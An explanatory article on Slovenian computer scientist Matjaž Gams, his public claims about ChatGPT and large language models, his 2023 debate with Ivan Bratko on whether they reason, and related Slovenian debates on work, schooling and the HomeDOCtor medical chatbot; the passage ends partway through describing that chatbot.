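# Matjaž Gams on ChatGPT, large language models and AI's social impact in Slovenia

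## Matjaž Gams and the record of his statements on ChatGPT

Matjaž Gams is a Slovenian computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, the country's largest research institute. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has urged Slovenians to use it and similar programs. He has argued in a newspaper, lectures and conference papers that such programs make people more productive and that machines more intelligent than people will follow. Ivan Bratko, who supervised his doctorate, considers the second claim nonsense. Most of what Gams has said is in Slovene, and only a small part of it is in print. The dates of his statements matter because a remark from March 2023 concerned a much weaker program than those Slovenians use at the end of 2026.

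### Career and posts

Gams was born in Ljubljana in 1954 and took his first degree at the city's university in 1978 with a thesis on generating chess endgames. He received his doctorate in 1989 for work on using multiple models in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in data instead of following a programmer's rules. These dates come from *Matjaž GAMS*, a biography by IAS, the Slovenian Academy of Engineering. It lists first among his achievements the "principle and paradox of multiple knowledge", roughly the idea that several heads know more than one and that the interaction between models matters more than any single algorithm. He became a full professor at the University of Ljubljana in 2011.

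Bratko also ran the institute's Department of Intelligent Systems until 2002, and Gams later succeeded him, according to Pija Kapitanovič (2023), a journalist at the daily newspaper *Delo*. The academy dates Gams's headship from 2004, which leaves two years unexplained. The annual report for 2019, Jožef Stefan Institute's *Department of Intelligent Systems E-9* (2022), lists Gams as head. Mitja Luštrek now heads the department, according to the institute's page *Intelligent Systems E9*, which doesn't date the handover. Several biographies of Gams, including the academy's, still describe him as head.

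Gams now leads the Agent Systems Group, a smaller unit that works on programs able to act on their own toward a goal. The institute states this in *Artificial Quantum Intelligence*, an undated notice for young researchers, which also lists him as executive editor of *Informatica*, a computing journal. In November 2025, his entry in the national research register, COBISS's *PhD Matjaž Gams*, still listed him as an active researcher.

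He has also helped to organise Information Society, an annual group of conferences in Ljubljana, for nearly 25 years, and he chaired its organising committee in 2023. The title page of *Slovenska konferenca o umetni inteligenci* (Luštrek, Gams and Piltaver, 2024) lists him and two colleagues as editors of the 2024 volume on artificial intelligence. His roles at the conference and the journal affect how far to trust his publications, since he helps run some of the places where he publishes.

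Gams was a member of the National Council, the upper chamber of Slovenia's parliament, whose members represent professions, employers, employees and localities. The ministry of education, science and sport addressed him as *državni svetnik*, national councillor, in *Odgovor na Vprašanja in pobudi državnega svetnika dr. Matjaža Gamsa* (2020), its reply to questions that he had raised, and the whole council had backed, about a draft law on research. The speaker's biography in *Superintelligence is coming*, a talk abstract put online by FEIT, the faculty of electrical engineering and information technologies in Skopje, wrongly describes him as a "science advisor" in the chamber from 2017 to 2022. The error probably comes from translation, because *svetnik* can mean either a councillor or a senior adviser.

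The seat for research then went to Radovan Stanislav Pejovnik, according to the list of elected members that the state electoral commission, DVK (2022), issued on 24 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT six days later, so Gams has spoken about it as a researcher and teacher, not as a legislator. He appears to have stayed involved in parliament, since his own page lists "recent events" there, but the two from 2025 concern the shrinking populations of small European nations and the environmental record of Slovenian farms.

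### How a language model learns and answers

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. The numbers that control those calculations, called weights, start out random, and training adjusts them to improve the predictions.

Alternator, a Slovenian science magazine, explains the correction using images of tissue labelled as cancer or not cancer. The network receives an image and returns a probability of cancer. The developers compute how far that probability is from the right answer, adjust the weights to reduce the gap, and repeat the process until the network gets most of the images right. Text is more convenient to train on because nobody has to label it, since the right answer is the next word on the page.

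The work for a chatbot has four steps. The first three follow the outline in *GPTs in research and education*, a set of slides on CERN's event server.

1. Developers gather text and clean it, and a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The network reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the text runs "Columbus discovered" and the following token is "America", the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to "America". A *p* of 0.1 costs 2.30, a *p* of 0.9 only 0.11. The training program shifts the weights a little to lower the average penalty, then does the same for billions of further tokens.
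3. People judge the model's answers, and a further round of training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Specialists call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. The CERN slides sum up its effect as "safe, but more stupid and obedient", which is a joke with some truth in it.
4. When a user asks something, the network computes probabilities for the first token of the reply, and the program picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It stops when the network produces a token that marks the end.

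The fourth step does not check the sentence against facts, so the model can produce a false statement that resembles many true ones as fluently as it produces a true one. Developers have since let models search the web, run small programs and reason at length in writing before replying. These changes have all reduced errors considerably, but the model still produces its text one token at a time.

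Gams's own account for beginners is looser. A slide from his public course, in *Kako z GPT doseči dvakratno povečanje produktivnosti?* (Gams, 2024), describes the whole web, "100 million years" of it, as joined together in an artificial brain. The slide gives no basis for the figure, which can hardly be reading time. In *Stroj za halucinacije*, an article in the magazine *GEA*, Sotov (2023) put the text behind GPT at 225 billion words, which a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would finish in about 1,700 years. Later models learned from far more text, but still not enough to take a hundred million years to read. Networks also don't store the web intact. Training leaves a set of weights that can reproduce some passages word for word, but not most. Gams acknowledged that he was simplifying when he told Kapitanovič that it is not too much of a lie to say these programs pack the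 entire web into their networks.

OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 had been a subject for specialists, and Bratko recalled a conference at which two leading researchers gave their opinion of it. ChatGPT let anyone use a successor for free by typing into a text box. It also wrote Slovene, and Bratko, who was no enthusiast, told Kapitanovič that it was by far the best program for generating Slovene text, despite the many domestic projects devoted to the language. A tool that could write a school essay or a formal complaint in a language of some two million speakers was news in Slovenia, and newspapers needed people who could explain it. *Delo* turned to two professors it presented as pioneers of intelligent systems. The audience for such explanations has kept growing. According to statistics office figures in Primorske novice's *Umetno inteligenco uporabljata že skoraj dve tretjini prebivalcev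 Slovenije* (2026), 62 percent of people in Slovenia used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up 24 percentage points in a year.

### The record by date

Gams's known statements on language models fall into a handful of kinds, and they deserve unequal trust.

| Date | Item | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2023 | Kapitanovič's interview with Gams and Bratko in *Delo* | Newspaper interview | High: firm date, a journalist's questions, an opponent in the conversation |
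| 2023 | Papers on ChatGPT and consciousness, and on ChatGPT in a medical platform | Conference papers | Medium: worked-out arguments for a specialist audience |
| By May 2024 | Article with Sebastjan Kramar on consciousness and the Turing test | Research article | High as evidence of the limits he sees |
| May 2024 | Public course on GPT and productivity | Slides and exercises | Medium: his own material, in note form |
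| 2024 and 2025 | Further conference papers | Conference papers | Medium |
| December 2025 | Lectures on intelligent systems | Exam questions | Low: topics without his answers |
| Undated, after 2022 | *Superintelligence is coming* | Talk abstract | Medium for his forecasts, low for dating them |
| Undated | *Artificial Quantum Intelligence* | Research programme | Low: a plan written to attract applicants |

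The full-page *Delo* interview has as its headline the question of whether ChatGPT is the road to superintelligence. It appeared eleven days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Gams already pointed to that model's ability to take in images. He called ChatGPT a phenomenal achievement and said his group had told students and co-workers to use it whenever they wrote or programmed. Kapitanovič asked Gams and Bratko about bias, hardware, labels for machine-written text and the legal status of AI. Bratko contradicted Gams several times, mostly over whether such a program can reason, and no other item shows Gams answering an informed critic. The interview's weakness is its age, since both men were judging programs that were a few months old at most, and some of their examples were out of date within a year or two.

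Gams is more cautious in his research papers than in his interview. The institute's publication list includes the two conference papers of 2023, and the article with Kramar, a colleague in the department, discusses consciousness at length. In the 2024 course, which drew people interested in productivity, Gams put the article's abstract on a slide headed "what it cannot do". He draws distinctions for researchers that he tends to drop for a general audience, so a quotation from one setting can misrepresent what he says in the other.

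The course was about how to double one's productivity with GPT, which is quite easy according to the second slide. It ran for three 45-minute sessions with 15 minutes for questions, and participants worked along on their own computers. Jožef Stefan Institute (2024) issued a separate sheet of exercises, the first of which shows how to access ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. A sentence on the slides may be Gams's view or sample output that he wanted participants to see, so the slides need careful handling as evidence of his opinions. Many of them contain text that ChatGPT wrote, including a rhymed proof that there are infinitely many primes and a comic intelligence test, and Dragan Gostimirović made the chart of medical exam scores.

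The date of *Superintelligence is coming* is the hardest to establish. The text must have been written after Gams's National Council term ended in 2022, perhaps two years or more after, although its web address suggests 2020. The biography describes that term as past, and the abstract refers to large language models as a familiar technology and to HomeDOCtor, his group's medical chatbot, as a service already in operation. The date matters because Gams writes that superintelligence may arrive "within the next few years", and we can't tell which years he means without knowing when he wrote it.

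The notice on quantum computing poses a similar problem, and it reads oddly alongside the talk. It appears under Gams's name and describes language models as still lacking "self-awareness, reasoning, and adaptability", shortcomings that a three-year programme is supposed to help overcome. It also credits him with fifty years of work on superintelligence, a period that begins before he earned his first degree.

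Gams still covers the subject in his teaching. A page announcing joint lectures for 2 December 2025 lists questions for his students in the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Inteligentni sistemi and robotika*. One asks them to describe GPT models "in terms of functionality, intelligence and the Turing test". Another asks why his theory of multiple knowledge is relevant to language models.

### What is missing

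Gams has made most of his statements about ChatGPT in lectures. According to the quantum notice, he lectured on language models to 3,000 people in a single year, and on his own page he offers an invited talk to any conference or society that can bring twenty listeners. With twenty listeners at each, that would be 150 lectures. The true number is surely lower, but even a few dozen lectures would contain far more than the written record. No recording, transcript or attendee's account is known, and only the slides of the May 2024 course give a close view of what such an audience heard.

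The press record is nearly as thin. The only known interview with him about ChatGPT is in *Delo*. No broadcast interview on the subject is known from the public broadcaster RTV Slovenija or the commercial news outlet 24ur, though the newspapers *Dnevnik* and *Večer* and the portal Siol may well have published others. The interview linked on his own page is about his book on Slovenian myths. In October 2026, the Slovenian Conference on Artificial Intelligence, whose proceedings he had co-edited two years before, held a round table on machine understanding at the institute. *Primorske novice* quoted Bratko and three others in its coverage, but not Gams.

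No known statement by Gams dates from the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, when a first impression would have been most telling. A larger gap is that he is not known to have said which parts of his 2023 remarks to *Delo* he would now change, or to have assessed the models of 2026 by name.

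## Whether language models can think: Gams and Ivan Bratko

In March 2023, Gams and Bratko agreed that ChatGPT was useful but disagreed about whether a program that predicts text can reason, and about whether later versions would do much better. Bratko's doubts came from an older branch of AI. He wrote *Prolog Programming for Artificial Intelligence*, a widely cited textbook on a language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer deduces what follows. In May 2026, Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, gave him the Golden Order of Merit for his pioneering work in AI, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Presidential Forum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

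### The exchange in *Delo*

Kapitanovič began by asking whether ChatGPT was revolutionary at all, since language models were decades old. Bratko replied that five years earlier he wouldn't have expected such progress, but that the technology was too simple for anyone to call it really intelligent. Gams called it a phenomenal achievement.

Bratko's main argument was that ChatGPT contains no explicit representation of what a text means, and so has practically no chance of reasoning correctly. A person can read an explicit representation, and a program can calculate with it. For example, a Prolog program might contain the fact that a glass holds water and the rule that water at rest stands no higher than the rim of its container. It would always deduce that the water in the glass is no higher than the rim. A language model has only its weights and the text it is given. Bratko called the result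 a brilliant façade with no real content behind it.

Bratko and his students had given ChatGPT several physics problems, and it made bigger mistakes than primary-school pupils do. In one answer, the surface of the water was above the top of its container. He said such errors do no harm in fiction because the reader supplies the meaning. He expected them to do as much harm in programming as in physics, and thought it unrealistic to expect ChatGPT to develop larger useful systems by itself. He recalled that the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila had both said that GPT-3 did not know what it was talking about. He gave more weight to Bengio's opinion because Bengio works on neural networks himself.

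Gams didn't dispute the physics mistakes. He answered that GPT-4 could already think twice as well and that critics should wait a few years. He didn't say how he had measured the improvement. He called the program a child that was still learning and showed great promise. Bratko replied that such a child had little chance of learning anything great.

The comparison with a child is misleading about how chatbots learn. Gams said that these programs learn from day to day and that most of their earlier blunders were already in the past. But chatbots improve mainly because developers train and release new versions. Jamšek, Smodiš and colleagues (2025) point out in *Primerjava lastnosti človeške kognicije in umetne inteligence*, a conference paper Gams co-wrote, that models typically don't change their weights while people use them.

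Gams also complained that the press reported only the failures, as it did with Tesla cars, which he said, without giving a source, were five to ten times safer than ordinary vehicles. He was right that a few funny errors reveal little about how often a system fails. But that doesn't address Bratko's concern that a program may change a text's meaning when rewording it, and that a user who doesn't know the subject won't notice. Gams's advice to check the output helps only users who know the subject.

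They disagreed most about what would bring progress. Gams believed that the networks answered from their own model of the world and were developing at a phenomenal speed. Bratko thought that ChatGPT had already reached diminishing returns, so more data would not help much. Formal ways of expressing meaning, and algorithms for reasoning with them, had long existed, but language models used neither. He preferred neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules of logic, though he admitted that it had not yet produced a breakthrough.

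Gams conceded that ChatGPT was not a superintelligence, but he considered it a milestone comparable to the first time a computer beat a person at chess. That comparison supports Bratko's view at least as well as Gams's, because chess programs went on to beat every human player and still couldn't do anything else.

### Bratko's predictions and the models of 2026

Bratko's prediction about large programs has proved the least accurate. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and Anthropic's model Claude did the job in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. Bratko had said that ChatGPT couldn't do such work by itself, and Claude didn't work alone. Claude could also use the old program to see exactly what the new one had to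 do, which is easier than deciding what to build. Even so, the rewrite went far beyond what Bratko thought realistic. Gams's remark that everyone could now program in ordinary language has proved much more accurate.

Results from less clearly defined work support Bratko more. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. The models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. They resemble a façade in that they can't tell their good work from their bad, but there is a lot behind it.

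Bratko's inference from physics to programming has clearly failed, but there is less evidence on physics itself. He is not known to have published his problems or tried them on a current model. Jamšek and colleagues put common-sense and causal reasoning at 35 percent of the human level in 2022 and 60 percent in 2025, though these are their own estimates rather than measurements. At the institute's round table in October 2026, the computer scientist Marko Robnik Šikonja said that models do especially well in fields with clear rules, such as mathematics, and are much less reliable on questions about social relations. Elementary physics has clear rules, so it should be among their better subjects.

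He was partly right about data. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Just training the ChatGPT of 2023 on more text would probably not have produced the models of 2026. But those models are still neural networks that write one token at a time. Their developers got past the supposed limit without adding the explicit treatment of meaning that Bratko considered essential.

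His claim about logic was already doubtful in May 2024, when Gams showed his course a puzzle about an island where some people always tell the truth and the rest always lie. A says that B is a liar. B says that A and C are of the same type. C says that B is a liar. ChatGPT tried both possibilities for A:

- If A tells the truth, B is a liar, so A and C are of different types and C is a liar too. But then C's statement about B is false and B tells the truth, which is a contradiction.
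- If A lies, B tells the truth, so C is of the same type as A and also lies. All three statements fit.

The second case is the only solution. Such puzzles are common on the web, so ChatGPT may have followed a familiar pattern. That explanation does not apply to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Anthropic posted Claude's five-page solution on 2 December 2026, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

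The proof checkers are the best argument for Bratko's side. A checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and it works on the kind of explicit formalism that he accused language models of ignoring. In 2023 he warned that a model's output looks sensible without any guarantee that it is correct, and a checker provides that guarantee. Developers now combine language models with checkers for software too. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. When a symbolic program verifies a neural network's proofs, the two make up a neuro-symbolic system in a fairly plain sense. But the checker only confirmed the argument about invariant subspaces. A language model found it, which Bratko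 had thought such models couldn't do.

Bratko now uses a different test. According to Primorske novice, he argued at the October round table that we can judge a machine's understanding much as we judge a person's, by its answers and conduct. For keeping AI under control, he thought it mattered most whether a system responds as we would expect of someone who understands the task. In 2023 he had argued partly from the program's behaviour, with the example of the water in the container, and partly from its lack of an explicit representation of meaning. The second argument matters little under his 2026 test, because a system without such a representation could still pass. The newspaper did not report whether he thinks today's models pass this test.

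Some participants did not find the question useful. The philosopher Olga Markič said that there is no agreed definition of understanding even for people, who can believe for a long time that they understand something and then find they were wrong. Filip Dobranić, of the Institute of Contemporary History, said that users often care more about whether a tool does the job they need than about what happens in its "thinking".

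Bratko still holds one part of his earlier position, that AI systems should justify their answers so that people can judge the arguments as they would a fallible expert's. He and Ana Farič gave an example in a paper that Slana Ozimič, Trpin and colleagues (2023) published in the conference proceedings *Kognitivna znanost*. American courts estimate an offender's risk of reoffending with COMPAS, a secret algorithm that uses 137 pieces of information about the offender. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reached very similar accuracy with three if-then rules that anyone can read. Language models can also write out their reasons, but these are harder to trust than Rudin's rules, and Jamšek and colleagues warn of convincing rationalisations without understanding.

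In the same paper, Gams and his co-authors come close to Bratko's view. They argue that nobody has yet found a way to combine statistical patterns, symbols, causes, remembered events and bodily experience in one consistent model of the world. They connect this with Gams's principle of multiple knowledge and conclude that another breakthrough seems necessary. Gams's undated notice on quantum computing also lists reasoning among the things language models lack. He therefore concedes in print much of what he resisted in *Delo*. He still differs from Bratko in considering language models unfinished, whereas Bratko called them the wrong road. The 2025 paper was too cautious in saying, a year before Claude's proof, that on really new problems models often recombine what they know and don't make true discoveries.

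### The Turing test and consciousness

In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Consciousness and Its Capability to Pass the Turing Test* (2024), Gams and Sebastjan Kramar examined how close ChatGPT had come to a human mind. They ranked versions of the Turing test by difficulty, starting with the classic short written conversation. The harder versions are one with expert questioners who try to expose the machine, a physical one, and two still harder ones that they call "total" and "truly total". They reviewed the literature and held many conversations with ChatGPT, using their expertise to plan them. They concluded that ChatGPT came close to passing with naive questioners but that experienced ones exposed it easily.

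For consciousness they turned to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed. The theory starts from five properties that every experience is supposed to have and asks what a physical system needs in order to have them. Mono (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test, Failing Consciousness*, sets them out as follows:

- **Intrinsic existence:** an experience exists for itself, so the system must have causal power over its own states.
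- **Composition:** an experience has several elements, such as colours and sounds.
- **Information:** each experience is specific and rules out countless others.
- **Integration:** an experience is a whole that doesn't reduce to independent parts.
- **Exclusion:** an experience has definite content and boundaries.

Φ (phi) measures how much information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. If a system can be split into independent parts without losing information, its Φ is zero. The human brain, with its dense loops of connections, has a high Φ, while ordinary digital processors have a negligible one.

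Gams and Kramar found that ChatGPT did better than earlier AI systems in some respects but fell far short of consciousness, especially in comparison with living beings. This result depends heavily on their choice of integrated information theory, which defines consciousness by the causes at work inside a system rather than by what the system can do. A far more capable model on similar chips would therefore get much the same result. Kolenik and Gams (2019), in *The State of the Integrated Information Theory, its Boundary Cases*, had already called the tools for calculating a system's level of consciousness unreliable because of the shortcuts they take.

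The finding on the Turing test soon needed an update. In 2024, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4 for a person in 54 percent of conversations, against 67 percent for real people. In 2025 they ran a three-party version, in which the judge talks to a person and a program and decides which is which. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 percent of trials, as Mono notes. These judges were not experts and had only five minutes, so the result fits the distinction that Gams and Kramar drew between naive and experienced questioners. But it makes Gams's slide of May 2024 out of date, because the slide listed the Turing test without qualification among the things GPT cannot do.

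The same list included consciousness, and another slide stated that GPT has no consciousness or feelings and is not a living being, adding that an aeroplane isn't one either. Yet in *Intelligent Revolution*, a conference paper from the same year, Gams wrote of "human-like properties such as consciousness" that are "observed in advanced GPT models". In support he cited his article with Kramar, which had concluded the opposite. He may have meant that the models imitate conscious behaviour, since the next sentence describes them as beginning to mimic cognitive processes. In October 2025 he and his co-authors rated the consciousness of both the 2022 and 2025 models at 0 percent of the human level. The sentence in *Intelligent Revolution* was probably careless writing, not a change of mind.

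Zero is also too confident an estimate. Jamšek and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, and a lack of evidence is a weak basis for an exact figure. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that no one, including experts, knows whether the most advanced systems are conscious or soon will be.

In 2023, Kapitanovič asked whether AI would ever have the status of a living being. "Nonsense, never," Bratko answered. Gams agreed that it should not, but said people would have to think about it once AI passed the Turing test. He said we may not simply "switch off" a dog as we can a car or a program, and asked whether we could do that to a truly conscious and intelligent program.

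He treated passing the Turing test and being conscious as one condition here. People protect dogs because they can suffer, though no dog can pass the test. A program that passes may feel nothing, as Mono and Jamšek and colleagues both insist. The most charitable reading is that passing the test raises the question of whether a program may be switched off, and consciousness settles it. GPT-4.5 has since passed the test, at least with ordinary judges. Gams's later papers deny that language models are conscious and recommend treating them as very capable tools without feelings, which implies that anyone may switch them off. He is not known to have returned to the question.

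### The IQ figures

In *Kako zanesljivi so klimatografski, demografski in AI modeli?*, a conference paper from October 2025, Gams estimated the IQ of GPT-3 at about 100–120 and that of GPT-4 at 130–150. He added that the IQ of language models rises by about 20–30 points per generation.

An IQ score describes a person's position among other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. A score of 130 is therefore (130 − 100) / 15 = 2 standard deviations above the average. If scores follow the normal bell curve, the shares are these:

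| IQ | Standard deviations above average | Share of people with a higher score | One person in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 120 | 1.33 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 130 | 2 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 150 | 3.33 | 0.04% | 2,300 |
| 155 | 3.67 | 0.01% | 8,100 |

Gams's IQ range for GPT-4 is very wide. In a country of two million people, about 45,000 would score above 130 and fewer than 900 above 150. He wrote that only about 1% of the population is smarter than GPT-4, which corresponds to an IQ of about 135. At an IQ of 150, the share would be less than a twentieth of that.

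In his slides of May 2024 he gave an IQ of 155, above the range he later gave for GPT-4, the strongest OpenAI model in the course. He named no source, and on a later slide he asked whether the figure was real. It matches the verbal IQ that the psychologist Eka Roivainen reported for ChatGPT in *Scientific American* in March 2023. A verbal score covers only the part of an intelligence test that best suits a language model.

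Gams cited two papers for the 2025 figures, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by researchers at Microsoft. The first gives GPT-4's results on school and professional exams, and the second describes how it handled tasks that the researchers devised. Neither appears to contain an IQ score. Gams attributed the trend across generations to data from OpenAI and Anthropic, but two papers from the spring of 2023, both mainly about GPT-4, could not establish it.

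The main difficulty, which better sources would not remove, is that an IQ test is less informative about a model than about a person. People's abilities tend to correlate, so someone who does well on a few dozen puzzles will probably do well at much else. A model's abilities are far more uneven. In 2025, Jamšek and colleagues put language at 98 percent of the human level, memory at 65 percent, and the ability to monitor one's own thinking at 35 percent. A model may also have seen the test questions, or close copies of them, in its training text.

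At 25 points per generation, a model that scores 150 would also reach the end of the scale's usable range in two more generations. It would then score 200, which one person in 76 billion would exceed.

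## Work, education, medicine and public debate

In 2023 Gams urged everyone who hadn't tried ChatGPT to do so as soon as possible, and said his students and co-workers had instructions to use it for everything they wrote or programmed. According to statistics office figures in Primorske novice, Slovenians' use of such programs tripled between 2024 and 2026, and 71 percent of employees now use generative AI, up from 43 percent a year earlier. The most common purpose is finding information, which 58 percent of respondents named. Just under a third use it to write, summarise or translate, and 7 percent use it to program.

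### Productivity and jobs

Gams told Kapitanovič that he drafts scientific texts in everyday language and has the program turn them into scientific prose, which takes two seconds instead of at least a few hours. He saw no reason to do what a machine can do. He was even more impressed by its use for programming. Previously, he said, only people who knew a formal programming language could program, but now anyone could get a range of tasks done by describing them in detail, as they would to an assistant. He thought the public had missed this change.

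Participants in his May 2024 course tried it themselves. One exercise in *Tečaj GPT*, the Jožef Stefan Institute's participant sheet, is to request a game in which 100 triangles and 100 squares bounce off the edges of the screen. A shape should explode when clicked, and the word "BOOM" should appear for exactly three seconds. The exercise suits beginners because they can see whether the program works. A program that calculates wages can be wrong without anyone noticing, so a user who can't read code needs another way to test it.

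The course promised to double people's productivity, and Gams wrote on his slides that the gains in practice ranged from zero to tenfold and averaged twofold. He gave no source, number of people or list of tasks, so the average is probably an impression from his own group. In the method he taught, the user chooses the type of text, supplies a similar one as a model, gives the program a role such as doctor or co-author, and adds a few ideas. After the first draft, the user asks for changes, saves the good parts, checks the facts and finishes the text by hand.

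One of Gams's examples shows how ChatGPT can change the meaning of a letter when editing it. A man writes to the municipal waste company that it has knocked over his bin again and ignored three letters of protest, and he asks ChatGPT to make the letter more polite. ChatGPT adds a suggestion that his earlier letters may have been unclear or may not have reached the right people, and a proposal to meet. Bratko had warned in *Delo* about this kind of change in meaning, but Gams did not comment on it on the slide.

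The note "2h vs 1h" on Gams's last slide describes a doubling of speed that is plausible for a letter or a summary but not for most people's jobs. Doubling the output of a 40-hour week would require saving 20 hours. Someone who spends 14 hours a week on writing and does it twice as fast saves seven. That person does 40 hours' work in 33, a gain of about 21 percent (40 / 33 = 1.21). Even if the writing went ten times as fast, the week's output would rise by only 46 percent, because the other 26 hours of work would take as long as before.

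The course was about people who keep their jobs. If everyone in an office works twice as fast and customers don't want more of what it produces, the employer needs only half the staff. In *Intelligent Revolution*, from the same year, Gams warned that AI "could lead to widespread job displacement" and that the economy, schools and social safety nets would need rethinking. He named no occupations, numbers or dates. He is not known to have explained how this warning fits with his advice to adopt the programs at once, but the two are compatible because a worker may be wise to learn a tool even if it reduces the total number of jobs.

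*Zaključki in priporočila 6. predsedničinega foruma* (Predsednica Republike Slovenije, 2026) reports on a forum about AI that President Pirc Musar held in May 2026. It cites forecasts that AI will automate or transform 10 to 30 percent of work tasks in technologically advanced regions by 2030, and adds that this could mean 100,000 to 300,000 fewer people in traditional forms of employment in Slovenia. The country has roughly a million workers, so these figures seem to come from applying the percentages for tasks directly to people. That is a mistake, because a worker whose tasks are 20 percent automated usually still has a job, and a transformed task still needs someone to do it.

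Slovenian companies are also moving cautiously. The share using AI rose from 22 to 38 percent in a year, and is 83 percent among large companies, but nearly half of the companies in a survey cited at the forum planned to spend no more than €10,000 on it. That is enough for subscriptions and some training, but hardly enough to replace a department. Robnik Šikonja said that even welders are not safe from AI but that it will not replace us, according to SUJT's *Interview with Prof Dr Marko Robnik Šikonja* (2025), a two-sentence summary on a website at his faculty.

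### Schools and human intelligence

Kapitanovič asked Gams whether people were right to fear that chatbots would make them stupid, given that children still learn to calculate by hand despite calculators. He answered that human intelligence is known to correlate with the use of tools. The last big jump came with mobile phones, he said, when average intelligence rose even though people stopped memorising phone numbers. Since then people had stagnated mentally because they had no new tool, and he hoped ChatGPT would raise intelligence again.

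Research on IQ scores does not support the part about phones. Scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries for most of the twentieth century, long before anyone carried a phone. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied the test results of Norwegian conscripts. Scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and fell for those born later, even between brothers. The men born in 1975 took the test in about 1994 and the youngest, born in 1991, in about 2010. Mobile phones became universal in Norway between those dates. The decline doesn't show that phones did harm, but scores did not jump as phones spread.

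Gams's later version of the claim is easier to defend. In *Intelligent Revolution* he argued that a measure of people's intellectual capacity should include the devices they use, and he cited the theory of the extended mind, which holds that a phone can be part of its owner's thinking. A person can answer more questions with a phone than without one. But including devices changes the meaning of "intelligence", and it doesn't answer Kapitanovič, who had asked what happens to the abilities people stop practising.

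A pupil who uses a chatbot may produce better work but learn less. At the president's forum, the education panel warned that Slovenian schools still assess the finished product rather than the pupil's understanding. The panel wanted pupils to defend their projects, document their work with AI and explain how they reached a solution.

Teachers would have to learn how to assess such work, but according to the panel, 69 percent of Slovenian teachers say they lack the knowledge to teach with AI. Slovenia is one of the few European countries without systematic computing lessons. The panel called the current one hour in the seventh grade insufficient and recommended three hours a week in the last three grades of primary school and in at least the first two years of secondary school.

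Gams had called for AI courses in primary schools two years earlier, as one of the best ways to stop AI from widening inequality. He didn't say what the courses should contain or who would teach them. The panel expected a shortage of teachers and proposed letting specialists from industry teach some classes. Ninety-three percent of pupils and students already use generative AI.

His own course gives some idea of what he would teach. The second exercise was on using Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sources to check whether something is true. Its topics were vaccines, the flat Earth and the claim that Columbus discovered America. The Columbus claim is the most instructive because a search can't settle it. People had lived in America for thousands of years and Norse sailors had landed there about five centuries before Columbus, so the answer depends on what "discovered" means. The flat Earth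 is a much less useful exercise, since participants already know the answer.

The slides later include a harder case, without a warning. Gams gave ChatGPT a link to the land registry act and asked which documents allow someone to enter an interim injunction in the register. An interim injunction is a court order, but the answer listed private contracts first and then explained how to register a purchase. A layperson would probably accept the answer because it is fluent and appears to be based on the act. Reading the relevant article of the act would reveal the error, but a Google search for the question might not.

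### HomeDOCtor

In medicine, Gams's group has built HomeDOCtor, a free chatbot that advises people in Slovenia on mild and moderate health problems and tells them whether to see a doctor. It began as a project by a student, Matic Zadobovšek. According to Jožef Stefan Institute's *Home Doctor app presentation*, he wrote an app that served as an interface to ChatGPT and planned to add material from medical books and a Slovenian health forum. The need is clear, as Jožef Stefan Institute's *HomeDOCtor* puts the number of people without a personal doctor at 140,000 and of women without a gynaecologist at 250,000.

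The present system uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that a program looks up relevant documents and passes them to a language model along with the question. Gams, Horvat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a Nationally Localized AI Chatbot for Personalized Primary Care Guidance*, describe the steps:

1. The developers collected Slovenian medical texts, including a manual of family medicine and official treatment protocols, and cut them into short passages. A passage might contain one rule for when to send a patient to a doctor.
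2. A model from OpenAI turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a user describes a problem, the system makes a vector of that text too. It compares the two vectors **a** and **b** by the cosine of the angle between them, **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|). The value is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated, so a complaint about a pounding head can match a passage on migraine that shares none of its words.
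4. The system takes the three to five closest passages and combines them with the user's question and 250 lines of standing instructions on safety and tone.
5. A language model, such as GPT-4o or Gemini, writes the answer.

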